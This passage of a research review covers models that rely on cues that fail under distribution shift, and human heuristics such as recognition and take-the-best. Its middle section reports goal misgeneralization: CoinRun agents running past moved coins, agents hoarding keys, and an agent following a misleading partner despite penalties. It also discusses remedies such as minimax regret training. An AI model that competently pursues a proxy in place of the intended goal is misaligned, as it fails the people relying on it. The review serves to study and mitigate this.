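| Chosen by a single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

A single image can't reveal the reversal, because the reversal changes only how often each combination of shape and color occurs. The researchers assumed the shape-only model was already available, so the experiment doesn't address how to find the stable cue.

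Falling back on shape is less accurate than reversing color, which would score 90%. But to reverse color, a model would have to extrapolate from training environments where the cues agreed on 65% or 70% of images to one where they agree on 30%, and nothing in the training data shows that this extrapolation is right.

An environment can also be unfamiliar without making a cue less reliable. If color were always right, the cues would agree on 75% of images, and if it were right 70% of the time, they would agree on 60%. Both rates are five points from the rate in the nearest training environment, so a distance test might flag both. Dropping color would lower accuracy by 25 points in the first case and raise it by 5 in the second.

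Detecting an unfamiliar context can be useful even when a model can't adapt to it. Müller and colleagues trained models to predict bicycle rentals in every season except winter. In winter, the squared error rose from 2.09 to 5.7 with context and from 2.21 to 6.08 without it, so context barely helped. But summaries of sets of observations separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, while features of single observations did little better than chance. A system could use these summaries to decide when to abstain.

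### Environments unlike any in training

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict what the model can adapt. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, fit one fixed predictor for each set of cues. They then use the training environments to learn to choose a set based on statistics of the unlabeled inputs, such as variances and correlations. They compare this with a more flexible model that lets every weight vary with those statistics.

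In their main example, the outcome y has an observed cause c and a hidden cause h, and the cue x carries information about h:

y = h + c + noise, x = h − c + noise.

If all the variances are 1 and the training data are undisturbed, a predictor that uses c and x has a squared error of 1.5, compared with 2 for c alone. Extra noise of variance w in x raises the first error to 1.5 + 0.25w, so c alone has the lower error once w exceeds 2. The system can detect this noise without labels because the noise makes x more variable. At w = 2 the two fixed predictors are equally good, but a flexible model could reach an error of 1.75 by halving the weight on x and adjusting the weight on c to match.

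In Zuo and Wang's simulations, the flexible model did better when training covered the shifts in the test and worse when it didn't. The table gives squared errors for tests with shifts of up to 4.

| Largest shift in training | Choosing among sets of cues | Varying every weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| 0 | 2.42 | 3.45 |

Results on real data were similar. On bicycle rentals, where each day was an environment and training days came from both years, the flexible model had an error of 30.4, compared with 33.8 for choosing cues and 35.1 for least squares. When the task was to predict income in new US states from a fixed set of statistics, the flexible model failed badly on Alaska, whose statistics lay far outside the training range, with an error of 24.11 compared with 0.89 for choosing cues and 0.78 for least squares. When a network learned the statistics instead,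 the flexible model and choosing cues performed almost equally well, and only slightly better than least squares.

Some networks do extrapolate well from context. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer a linear rule with ten weights from labelled examples. Labels make the problem easier because they show directly whether a relation has reversed. The weights of each rule form a direction in ten-dimensional space, and the training rules all lay within a chosen angle of one fixed direction. When that angle was below about 120°, the networks did well only on rules like those in training. When it was larger, they did about equally well on all rules, including nearly opposite ones. With noisy labels, the threshold was about 135°.

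These thresholds are demanding because, in ten dimensions, about 94% of all directions lie within 120° of a given one, and about 99% lie within 135°. Still, the networks extrapolated to some extent once the range reached 45°, which covers less than 1% of directions. With only a few examples in the context, the specialized networks also beat least squares on familiar rules, because they had learned which rules to expect.

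Two results are encouraging. *DADP* (2026) describes simulated-robot controllers that infer physical conditions from recent experience. They matched or beat the best rival methods in nearly all tests, and their advantage was largest when the physical parameters lay outside the training range. *DOME* (2026) trains a network to describe the environment an input comes from, and reports that even a simple adaptation method reached state-of-the-art results in familiar and new environments when given this description. But extrapolating to somewhat higher friction is probably easier than coping with a reversed cue, since more friction usually has the same kind of effect as it did in training.

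### What the training data must contain

A model can learn how much to rely on a cue only if its training data includes environments where the cue holds, environments where it fails, and an observable difference between them. The next table applies this to Colored MNIST. Each row has two equally common training environments, and the last column gives the best average accuracy a model could reach in them with plenty of unlabeled context.

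| Validity of color | Validity of shape | Agreement of the cues | Best accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 75% in both | 70% and 65% | 85% |
| 90% and 10% | 75% in both | 70% and 30% | 90% |
| 90% and 10% | Shape not visible | Not observable | 50% |
| 90% and 10% | 75% and 25% | 70% in both | 50% |

In the first row color never fails, so training gives the model no examples of failure to learn from. In the last two rows color does fail, but the unlabeled images look the same in both environments.

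Zuo and Wang's example has the same problem if the hidden cause h can also become more variable. Extra variation in h and extra noise in x have identical effects on the unlabeled data. If the added variance is 8, keeping x gives a squared error of 3.5 in either case. Dropping x gives an error of 10 if the variation is in h, and 2 if it is in x. No rule based only on unlabeled inputs can give the right answer in both cases, so the system would need labels or outside knowledge about which change is more likely.

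The failures in training can be milder than those in deployment. In Zuo and Wang's simulations, choosing among sets of cues worked as well after training on shifts of up to 2 as after training on shifts of up to 4. But training must include enough separate environments, because each one is a single example of how input statistics relate to a cue's validity.

If real failures are too rare, developers can create artificial ones. Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, first trained a transformer on sequences of labeled images from Waterbirds alone. It memorized the task and ignored the context, doing no better with 512 examples than with two. Shuffling the image features differently in each sequence forced it to use the context. They also tested it during training on images where the background was uninformative. This made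 it robust to the original backgrounds, but when they strengthened the background signal, it was right on every image where the cue held and wrong on all the others.

They then built many tasks from pairs of species, each with its own misleading cue, by copying some features of one species onto a minority of images of the other. A network trained on these tasks beat ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds, which it had never seen. The network still failed completely on the version with the strongest background signal, and worked well only until the added signal reached about 40% of the average strength of the image features. Because the cue was always uninformative in the images it had to classify during training, the network was learning to suppress misleading cues. To teach a network how much to rely on a cue, training would also need sequences in which the cue stays informative.

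## Why do trained agents keep following cues that have failed?

The models discussed so far mostly label inputs or predict numbers, whereas agents choose actions. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which the agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. If a cue predicts reward throughout training, the agent may learn to pursue the cue itself. It can then keep skillfully pursuing the cue in places where the cue no longer leads to reward.

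### A wrong goal or lost competence

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent earns little reward in a new environment but still acts capably, as if pursuing a proxy for the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random doesn't count, because it has lost its competence.

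"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" compares two explanations of an agent's path. The agent may have been heading for some goal, or it may have been a *device*, a fixed rule that reacts to whatever is in front of it. For a path τ, let p_agent(τ) be its average probability over all the goals an agent might have, and p_device(τ) its average probability over all such rules. Goal misgeneralization means that reward is low and p_agent(τ) is larger than p_device(τ) on average. In a small grid, a path that led straight to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of coming from an agent, while a path that wandered from an unfamiliar starting point had a 7% probability. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so the paper's other experiments inferred the proxy from what the agent did.

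*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds that the agent must still be able to do the intended task in the new environment, for example after a little extra training. Its definition doesn't require the network to contain a representation of a goal.

### CoinRun

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right end, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still navigated the levels well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

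Average scores obscure much of this failure because the coin is often on the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests the small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Run to the end" could mean moving right or moving to the wall that marks the end of a level. To find out which the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. Their training method also uses a *critic*, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. The two parts of the system had therefore learned different proxies for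 the coin.

In training, moving right earned exactly as much as seeking the coin. Colored MNIST contains some images on which shape and color disagree, but in these levels the two strategies never conflicted. The agent also couldn't detect later that it had run past a coin or that reaching the end of the level had brought no reward, because its network had no memory and received only the current screen.

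The agent missed the coin much less often when Langosco and colleagues added a few counterexamples to training by placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels. Larger shares, up to 20%, helped further. In a replication, Shah and colleagues found that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. One reason may be that the agent loses nothing by dropping the cue, because heading for the coin works in every level, including those where moving right fails.

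Other proxies were more persistent. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in a maze, with the cheese in the upper right corner and then anywhere within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Keys and reward were never perfectly correlated. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to value keys partly because it came across them more often than it received reward.

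### A partner that leads the wrong way

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that, unlike the CoinRun agent, could see that its cue had failed. It has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each episode. It isn't told the order, but it learned to follow a partner bot that knows the order and is often present. When Shah and colleagues replaced this bot with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated penalties and did far worse than a random policy. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward.

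The agent's inputs included its past rewards, so it had the evidence it needed. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), who built the agent, give the scoring rules in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*. The spheres form a cycle that the agent may follow in either direction. The first sphere and each correct next one earn +1. A wrong one earns −1, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first. A penalty therefore means the last two spheres it visited aren't neighbors in the cycle. Four spheres allow only three possible cycles, and a single penalty rules out two of them. Five spheres allow 12, and three penalties in a row for moves to new spheres leave only one.

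Suppose an episode has time for 40 visits among four spheres. An agent that follows the anti-expert throughout scores 1 − 39 = −38. An agent that follows it until the first penalty and then uses the cycle that the penalty reveals scores 1 − 1 + 38 = 38.

The agent didn't abandon the bot when penalized because its training never made doing so worthwhile. A deployed network's weights are normally fixed, so a penalty doesn't train it. The penalty is another input, and the agent will react to it usefully only if similar reactions earned reward in training. The training bot was sometimes absent, but when present it always followed the right order. A penalty could mean that the agent had strayed from the bot's route, but never that the bot was wrong, so the agent would have gained nothing by abandoning it.

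The way the training tasks became harder probably contributed too. In a small, empty world, Bhoopchand and colleagues saw the agent go through four phases. It explored, then followed the bot, then remembered the route after the bot had left, and finally found the right order by trying different ones without the bot. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains why training in more complex worlds stopped before the last phase. The researchers scored how much the agent gained from the bot. The score is about 0.75 for an agent that only follows, near 1 for one that also remembers, and near 0 for one that doesn't need the bot. The tasks became harder whenever the score passed a threshold, which kept it between about 0.75 and 0.85, so the agent never stopped needing the bot.

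Training without the bot would not have solved the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that an agent trained alone learned to avoid the spheres altogether, because a guess was more likely to bring a penalty than a reward. Agents learned to experiment only after they had learned to follow the bot, so the cue that later misled the agent had been necessary for learning the task.

### When the agent's own success changes the environment

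An agent can also make a cue fail by removing the conditions that made it useful. In a game that Shah and colleagues designed, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around them, so shields were worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, these agents often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this, because those episodes included periods without monsters.

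An agent that never stops learning can eventually correct such a mistake. In another of their games, the agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back after the last one was gone, the agent never recovered.

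### Preferences left over from earlier training

These games show that agents can learn the wrong goal, but not which wrong goal to expect. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this question by training agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The 12 training objects combined three colors with four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and 96 more on one object and then a second. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, recording which object it reached first in each of 100 episodes per pair. Some of the test objects had a color or shape that no agent had seen in training.

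The agents had learned to reach one object at a time, so nothing in training determined how they would choose between two. Their choices were nevertheless fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score s, such that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A)).

Excluding near ties, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

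Shape generally influenced these choices more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, the color of the maze walls, had the weakest. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second. An agent trained on a blue object and then on a red cross still strongly favored blue objects and the first object's shape. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent favored that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on another red object before the red cross favored crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone.

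Brown and Young predict such preferences with a method called *latent policy gradients*. It simulates the agent's training with ten adjustable numbers, w, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Let φ list an object's features. The object's value to the agent is

v = φ · Sw,

where S is a matrix, fitted to data from many agents, that describes how readily each feature gains value and how training on one feature affects others. The probability that the agent reaches the object when it is alone in the maze is 1/(1 + exp(−v)). Simulated training changes w until the goal's value reaches a target, 1/τ:

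w_new = w_old + (1/τ − v_old) · Sᵀφ / ‖Sᵀφ‖².

To see how this works, we can assume that all features gain value equally easily and don't affect each other, that every value starts at zero, and that the target is 1. Each object's value is then the sum of the values of its color and shape.

| Training goals | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
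| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the blue diamond keeps its full value because training on red crosses does nothing to lower it. In the third row, red already supplies half the target when the second stage begins. Red and cross share the remaining half, so the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the first stage.

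Some features are stronger than others in the fitted model. If all values start at zero, training on a red cross would put about two thirds of the value on the shape, while training on a red diamond would put slightly more on the color than on the shape. Predicting which cue an agent will follow therefore requires considering the particular combination of features as well as the general preference for shape.

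The method predicted the favored object in 88% of clear cases across 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version that considered only the last training goal was right in 77%, and one that ignored the order of the goals was right in 87%, so which goals the agents had trained on mattered much more than their order. Accuracy fell to 79% when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object. All the agents used the same kind of network and training algorithm and trained in at most two stages, with only one agent per training sequence. The general approach may carry over to other systems, but the preference for crosses probably won't.

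The equations also suggest how an agent can unlearn a cue. When the maze contains an unrewarded object, the simulated training lowers the value of that object's features, and lowers it more the more often the agent goes to the object. Agents therefore need to encounter situations in which following the old cue reduces their reward, and training on a new goal doesn't provide these by itself.

### Minimax regret training

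A developer who knows the proxy can add such situations by hand, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study methods that look for them automatically. *Regret* is the reward an agent misses compared with the best it could have done. For a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a level θ,

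G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99.5% of training mazes. A policy that always runs to that corner scores only about half a percentage point less than the best policy. Ordinary training maximizes average reward, but if its tolerance is one percentage point, meaning it can stop that far below the best average, it may settle on this policy. The policy will fail nearly every time in an environment where the cheese is always elsewhere. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy (the corner) from the goal (the cheese) is no larger than the tolerance. They don't claim it must happen, since the outcome also depends on which policies the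 network learns most easily.

Minimax regret training instead looks for

min over π of max over Λ of G(π; Λ),

where Λ is any mix of the available levels. An adversary chooses the mix that makes the policy's regret as large as possible. The policy that always runs to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, so the adversary chooses mazes where it isn't, however rare they were. The policy's regret is then close to 1, and training has a strong incentive to change it.

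When the agent can see the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has at most ε regret on every mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. This guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it holds only if their rewards are correct.

Regret also avoids a problem with the worst-case objectives discussed earlier. An adversary that minimized the agent's reward could choose mazes where the cheese is unreachable. Every policy scores zero in those mazes, so the agent would learn nothing. Their regret is also zero, because no policy could have done better.

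Practical methods only approximate the adversary. One keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those. For example, it might sample 10,000 mazes, 100 of which have the cheese away from the corner, and keep the 1,000 with the highest estimated regret. If the policy always runs to the corner, all 100 will be kept, and their share will rise from 1% to 10%. A more advanced method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the stored levels.

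Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these methods on three grid games. The proxy was the corner in the first game, a dish that usually held the cheese in the second, and collecting keys in the third. Agents given ordinary training learned the intended goal only once levels that distinguished it from the proxy made up about 10% of training in the first and third games, and about 1% in the second. In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%. When the researchers supplied the best possible score for each level, ACCEL succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

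Developers rarely know that score, so realistic methods use the highest reward the agent has achieved on the level. This worked badly in the key game. When chests were scarce, the agent hardly ever achieved a high score by chance, so the method underestimated the agent's regret on the levels it most needed. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also failed in at least some games when distinguishing levels were rare or absent, because the adversary could hardly find any. ACCEL could succeed even without such levels at the start if its edits could create them.

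For the partner-following agent, a simulator with only honest bots would have been useless to the adversary. Someone first has to think of a dishonest bot, or at least build a simulator that can produce one.

### Keeping several explanations

If no training case distinguishes the goal from the proxy, a system can still avoid committing to either. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. She has twice chosen a night flight that was the only nonstop option. Two explanations fit her choices perfectly. She may dislike high prices and night flights but dislike stops even more, or she may dislike stops but like paying more and flying at night. If the next list has a cheap daytime flight and an expensive night flight, both nonstop, the explanations lead to opposite choices, and an assistant that had kept both explanations could ask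 her which flight she prefers.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method of this kind, DivDis, for classifiers. It trains one network with several outputs, or *heads*. It requires all the heads to fit the training labels but encourages them to disagree on unlabeled inputs from the new environment. For cows and camels, one head might use the ground and another the animal's shape, and they would disagree about a cow on a beach. A few labels then show which head to use.

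This can show that the training data fit more than one rule before the system makes any errors. But it can miss a cue that no head has isolated, or produce heads that differ in irrelevant ways. And if every cow in the new photographs stands on grass, training won't push the heads to separate shape from ground.

In the partner task, "follow the bot" and "visit the spheres in the right order" would lead to the same move at first, because the agent doesn't know the order. The two rules can lead to different moves only after a penalty, so the agent would have to treat its past rewards as evidence about the bot.

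Shah and colleagues discuss the broader idea of a system that represents every function that fits its training data and defers to people when these functions disagree. They say this would take a lot of computation, and that it is hard to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. A system that acts only when all the functions agree may defer too often, while one that averages over them depends heavily on the prior probability assigned to each.

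### Asking a mentor

An agent can also ask for help when its situation seems unfamiliar, without working out alternative goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues tested this in CoinRun. Asking for help improved performance, but agents that used their network's internal state to decide when to ask tended to ask only after making a mistake. This is less surprising given the earlier finding about the critic, since estimates that hardly react to the coin can't show that it has moved.

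Chow's rule for abstaining would also work for deciding when to ask for help, but it requires a good estimate of the chance of failure. An agent that has learned to ignore the coin lacks that estimate, so it will keep moving right with confidence.

As with the earlier test for unfamiliar environments, an agent may react to a harmless change and ask for help it doesn't need. An anti-expert can look much like an honest bot moving through a familiar world. The penalties distinguish the two, so a detector that looked only at the surroundings would miss the anti-expert.

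### Dropping a cue or noticing that it has failed

| Remedy | What it teaches or detects | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly placed coins | To drop the cue | A developer who knows the proxy | Other proxies |
| Minimax regret in mazes | To drop the cue | Levels where the cue fails, with correct rewards | Failures the simulator can't produce |
| Honest and dishonest partners | To notice failure | Memory and observable rewards | Failures that bring no visible penalty |
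| Several hypotheses | That training left the answer open | Unlabeled data where the cues come apart | Cues that no hypothesis isolates |
| Asking a mentor | That the situation is unfamiliar | A mentor and a good detector | Failures in familiar-looking situations |

Dropping the cue was the right solution in CoinRun because the coin is visible, so an agent can head for it without knowing where coins usually are. The cheese is also visible, so minimax regret training taught agents to drop the cue there too. But the minimax regret objective doesn't itself require agents to drop cues. If the levels included both honest and dishonest partners, a policy that ignored all partners could have more regret than one that followed each partner until that partner proved wrong.

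In the four-sphere task, following the partner first scores higher on average than ignoring it if more than about a third of partners are honest. An agent that ignores the partner and tests orders efficiently can expect about 38.7 points from 40 visits. One that follows until the first penalty gets 40 with an honest partner and 38 with an anti-expert. The gain is small for an agent that already reasons perfectly, but Bhoopchand and colleagues' agents could not learn the task at all without the partner.

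Shah and colleagues note that the agent's developers proposed training it with a wider range of partner bots, so that it would learn to imitate selectively. What it learned would depend on the mix of bots. If nearly all of them were honest, ordinary training might not correct an agent that always followed, just as it did not correct the one that ran to the corner. If all of them were anti-experts, the agent would learn to distrust every partner, including honest ones.

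## How do people decide when to rely on a heuristic?

The agents in the previous section kept following cues because their training never rewarded them for stopping. People also learn cues from experience, and psychologists have studied when people's heuristics work and whether people notice when a heuristic fails.

A baseball player can catch a high ball by watching it and adjusting running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player reaches the landing point without estimating the ball's speed, its spin or the wind. The rule fails if the ball has just begun its flight. The player should then run so that the ball's image rises at a constant rate. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, use this example and argue that no heuristic is good or bad in itself. A heuristic's *ecological rationality* is how well it fits the environment where someone uses it.

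Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, list properties of an environment that affect how well simple strategies do, including how predictable the outcome is, how much data is available, how much the cues differ in importance and how much they overlap. One reason to study heuristics in relation to their environment is that, as *Cognitive success* points out, no method of predicting from past cases is reliable everywhere, or even the best available everywhere.

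### The recognition heuristic

Suppose someone has to say which of two cities is larger and has heard of only one of them. The *recognition heuristic* is to choose that one. Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002), in *Models of Ecological Rationality*, define its validity as

α = R / (R + W),

where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers the heuristic would give across all pairs in which the person recognizes exactly one object. Among 20 residents of Berlin, α averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities but only 0.64 for the ten largest seas.

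Recognizing a city helps people judge its size because large cities are in the news more. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted the articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of 83 German cities. The counts correlated 0.70 with population and 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognized the city. Recognition correlated 0.60 with population. Few residents recognized Essen and Dortmund, which are large but get little coverage.

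This explanation also suggests where the cue will fail. An advertiser can make a brand famous without improving the product, and people who judge quality by recognition will then overrate it.

### How knowing less can help

Goldstein and Gigerenzer imagine three sisters in Paris who take a test on the 100 largest German cities, picking the larger of two cities in each question. The youngest sister has heard of none of the cities, the middle one of 50 and the eldest of all 100. When a sister recognizes only one of the two cities, that city is the larger one 80% of the time. When she recognizes both, she relies on other knowledge and is right 60% of the time, a rate Goldstein and Gigerenzer call β. When she recognizes neither, she guesses.

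If a person recognizes n of N objects, the number of correct answers on a test of all possible pairs is

α · n(N − n) + β · n(n − 1)/2 + ½ · (N − n)(N − n − 1)/2.

| Sister | Pairs decided by recognition | Pairs decided by other knowledge | Pairs guessed | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest | 0 | 0 | 4,950 | 50% |
| Middle | 2,500 | 1,225 | 1,225 | 67.6% |
| Eldest | 0 | 4,950 | 0 | 60% |

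The middle sister wins because only she can use recognition. Accuracy would peak at 68.1% for someone who recognized 60 cities. *Evidence for and against a simple interpretation of the less-is-more effect* gives an example with the same validities but only ten objects, where accuracy peaks when six are recognized. Goldstein and Gigerenzer call this a *less-is-more effect* and prove that it occurs whenever α is greater than β, provided both stay constant as n changes.

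In practice, people who recognize more cities may also know more about them. Pachur, Todd and colleagues (2011) note in their review, *The recognition heuristic*, that this greatly reduces the effect. If the eldest sister's knowledge gave her the right answer 70% of the time, for instance, she would beat the middle sister.

The eldest sister has also lost the information about which cities people talk about. Suppose she had recognized the same 50 cities as her sister before she started studying. If she remembered which ones they were, she could still answer 2,500 questions with 80% accuracy and the rest with 60%, for an overall accuracy of 70.1%, and her extra knowledge would put her ahead of her sister.

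Observed less-is-more effects have been small. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 52 Chicago students on the 22 largest cities in Germany and the 22 largest in the United States. The students scored 71.4% on German cities and 71.1% on American ones. It is surprising that the scores were nearly equal, given how much more the students knew about their own country.

### Take-the-best

When people recognize both objects, they need other cues. *Take-the-best* is a heuristic for this case, and it has three rules:

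1. Look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop at the first cue that distinguishes the two objects.
3. Choose the object that this cue favors and ignore all the others.

Here, a cue's validity is calculated only from pairs of objects that the cue distinguishes. For German cities, the validity is 0.91 for having hosted a trade exposition and 0.87 for having a major-league soccer team. If neither city has hosted an exposition and only one has a team, take-the-best chooses the city with the team and ignores the remaining cues.

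Ignoring the remaining cues does not reduce accuracy if they could never outweigh the first one. Suppose three cues err independently and have validities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.70. Their odds of being right are 19, 4 and 2.3 to 1. Even if the last two both contradict the first, their combined odds are only 9.3 to 1, so the first is still more likely to be right. With validities of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the first has odds of 4 to 1 and the other two have combined odds of 7 to 1. When those two both contradict the first, take-the-best would still follow the first cue and would be right only 36% of the time.

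Take-the-best can also do well when the cues it ignores are useful. Gigerenzer and Brighton describe a comparison on 20 datasets, with questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half of the data and tested it on the other half. Multiple regression, which gives every cue a weight, fitted the first half better, but take-the-best predicted the second half better on average. Take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues per question, compared with 7.7 for regression. *Tallying*, which counts the cues in favor of each object without weighting them, also beat regression.

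### Bias and variance

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results with a standard formula for the expected squared error of a prediction:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Suppose a method learns from many samples of the same size. Its bias is the difference between its average conclusion and the truth, and its variance is how much its conclusions differ from sample to sample. Noise is variation in the outcome that no method could predict.

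Their example is a year of daily temperatures in London. They fitted curves of increasing complexity to random samples of 30 days. More complex curves always fitted the sample better, but a fairly simple one, a polynomial of degree 4, best predicted the other days, because the more complex curves had fitted random variation in the sample. In an artificial version where the true curve had degree 3, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve could match the true one.

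We can do the same calculation for a single cue. Suppose the outcome rises by 0.3 for each unit of the cue and also varies for other reasons, with the cue and the other variation each having a variance of 1. Ignoring the cue adds 0.3², or 0.09, to the average squared error of predictions. Estimating its effect from n examples adds about 1/n, because the estimate is imprecise. With fewer than about 11 examples, ignoring the cue therefore gives a smaller average error, even though the cue is valid and takes no effort to obtain.

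Take-the-best simplifies mainly by ignoring how the cues are related to each other. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a version that takes these relations into account when ordering the cues. The standard version predicted better in an artificial environment with strongly overlapping cues. It did worse in one where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the later ones combined, although in theory take-the-best has no bias there. Variance accounted for nearly all the difference in both cases. A heuristic's advantage therefore depends on how much data there is and how the alternatives use those data, as well as on whether the heuristic suits the structure of the environment.

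These results are about learning from small samples, and most of them provide little evidence about new environments. In the 20 datasets, the training and test halves came from the same source. Gigerenzer and Brighton cite a better test of performance in new environments, a study that compared 14 optimizing methods for investing with the rule of dividing money equally among all the options. The optimizing methods used ten years of stock data to choose investments for the following month, and none of them consistently earned more than equal division. Equal division doesn't use past data, so it has no estimates that a change in the market could make out of date.

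### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, argue that ignoring information is never the best policy if one can weight it properly. They start from ridge regression, which chooses the cue weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²,

where X contains the cues and y the outcomes. The first term measures how badly the weights fit the data, and the second penalizes large weights. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a *prior*, an assumption made before seeing the data, that the weights are probably close to zero. A larger θ means a stronger prior.

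Parpart and colleagues also assume that the direction of each cue is known, for example that a higher position in the league never makes a team less likely to win. As they strengthen the prior, the data have less influence on the weights, which all shrink toward zero but also become equal relative to each other. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect which object the model chooses, so in the limit the model is identical to tallying. A second model, whose prior reduces the influence of relations between cues, connects regression to both tallying and take-the-best.

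Regression and heuristics are therefore two ends of a scale. Parpart and colleagues tested models between regression and tallying on the same 20 datasets. A model with a prior of intermediate strength predicted best on every dataset, whatever the size of the training sample.

The single-cue example shows why. A person can ignore the estimated effect, use a fraction of it, or use it in full. The table gives the squared error that each policy adds.

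| Examples | Ignore the cue | Use the full estimate | Use the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.090 | 0.200 | 0.062 (31% of the estimate) |
| 11 | 0.090 | 0.091 | 0.045 (50%) |
| 50 | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.016 (82%) |

But to calculate the best fraction, a person has to know roughly how large such effects usually are. After five examples, someone who expected effects of about 1 instead of 0.3 would use 83% of the estimate and add an error of 0.14, which is more than they would add by ignoring the cue. Parpart and colleagues showed that a better intermediate weighting exists by comparing how accurate different prior strengths were on the test cases. A person facing a new problem still has to find that weighting.

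The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Gigerenzer and Brighton accept that take-the-best can lose, that its advantage depends on the amount of data, and that more flexible methods could reproduce any of its answers. They cite ridge regression as an example of useful bias. Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat ordinary regression when data are scarce, and that they do so because their built-in assumptions suit many real environments. Parpart and colleagues' claim that more information always helps sets aside limits on computation and assumes a correct prior.

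Researchers still dispute whether simplicity has any advantage of its own. Parpart and colleagues have the better argument on accuracy alone, since discarding a cue just means giving it a weight of zero, which is one of the weights a learner could choose. But a heuristic can still be a good choice for someone with little time or no basis for choosing a prior. Heuristics can also be combined with regression. *Robust priors for regularized regression* fits a heuristic first, then shrinks the regression weights toward the heuristic's solution instead of toward zero.

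### When people set recognition aside

People usually rely on recognition when it is a good guide. In one of Goldstein and Gigerenzer's experiments, 22 Chicago students compared pairs of German cities. When they recognized only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time.

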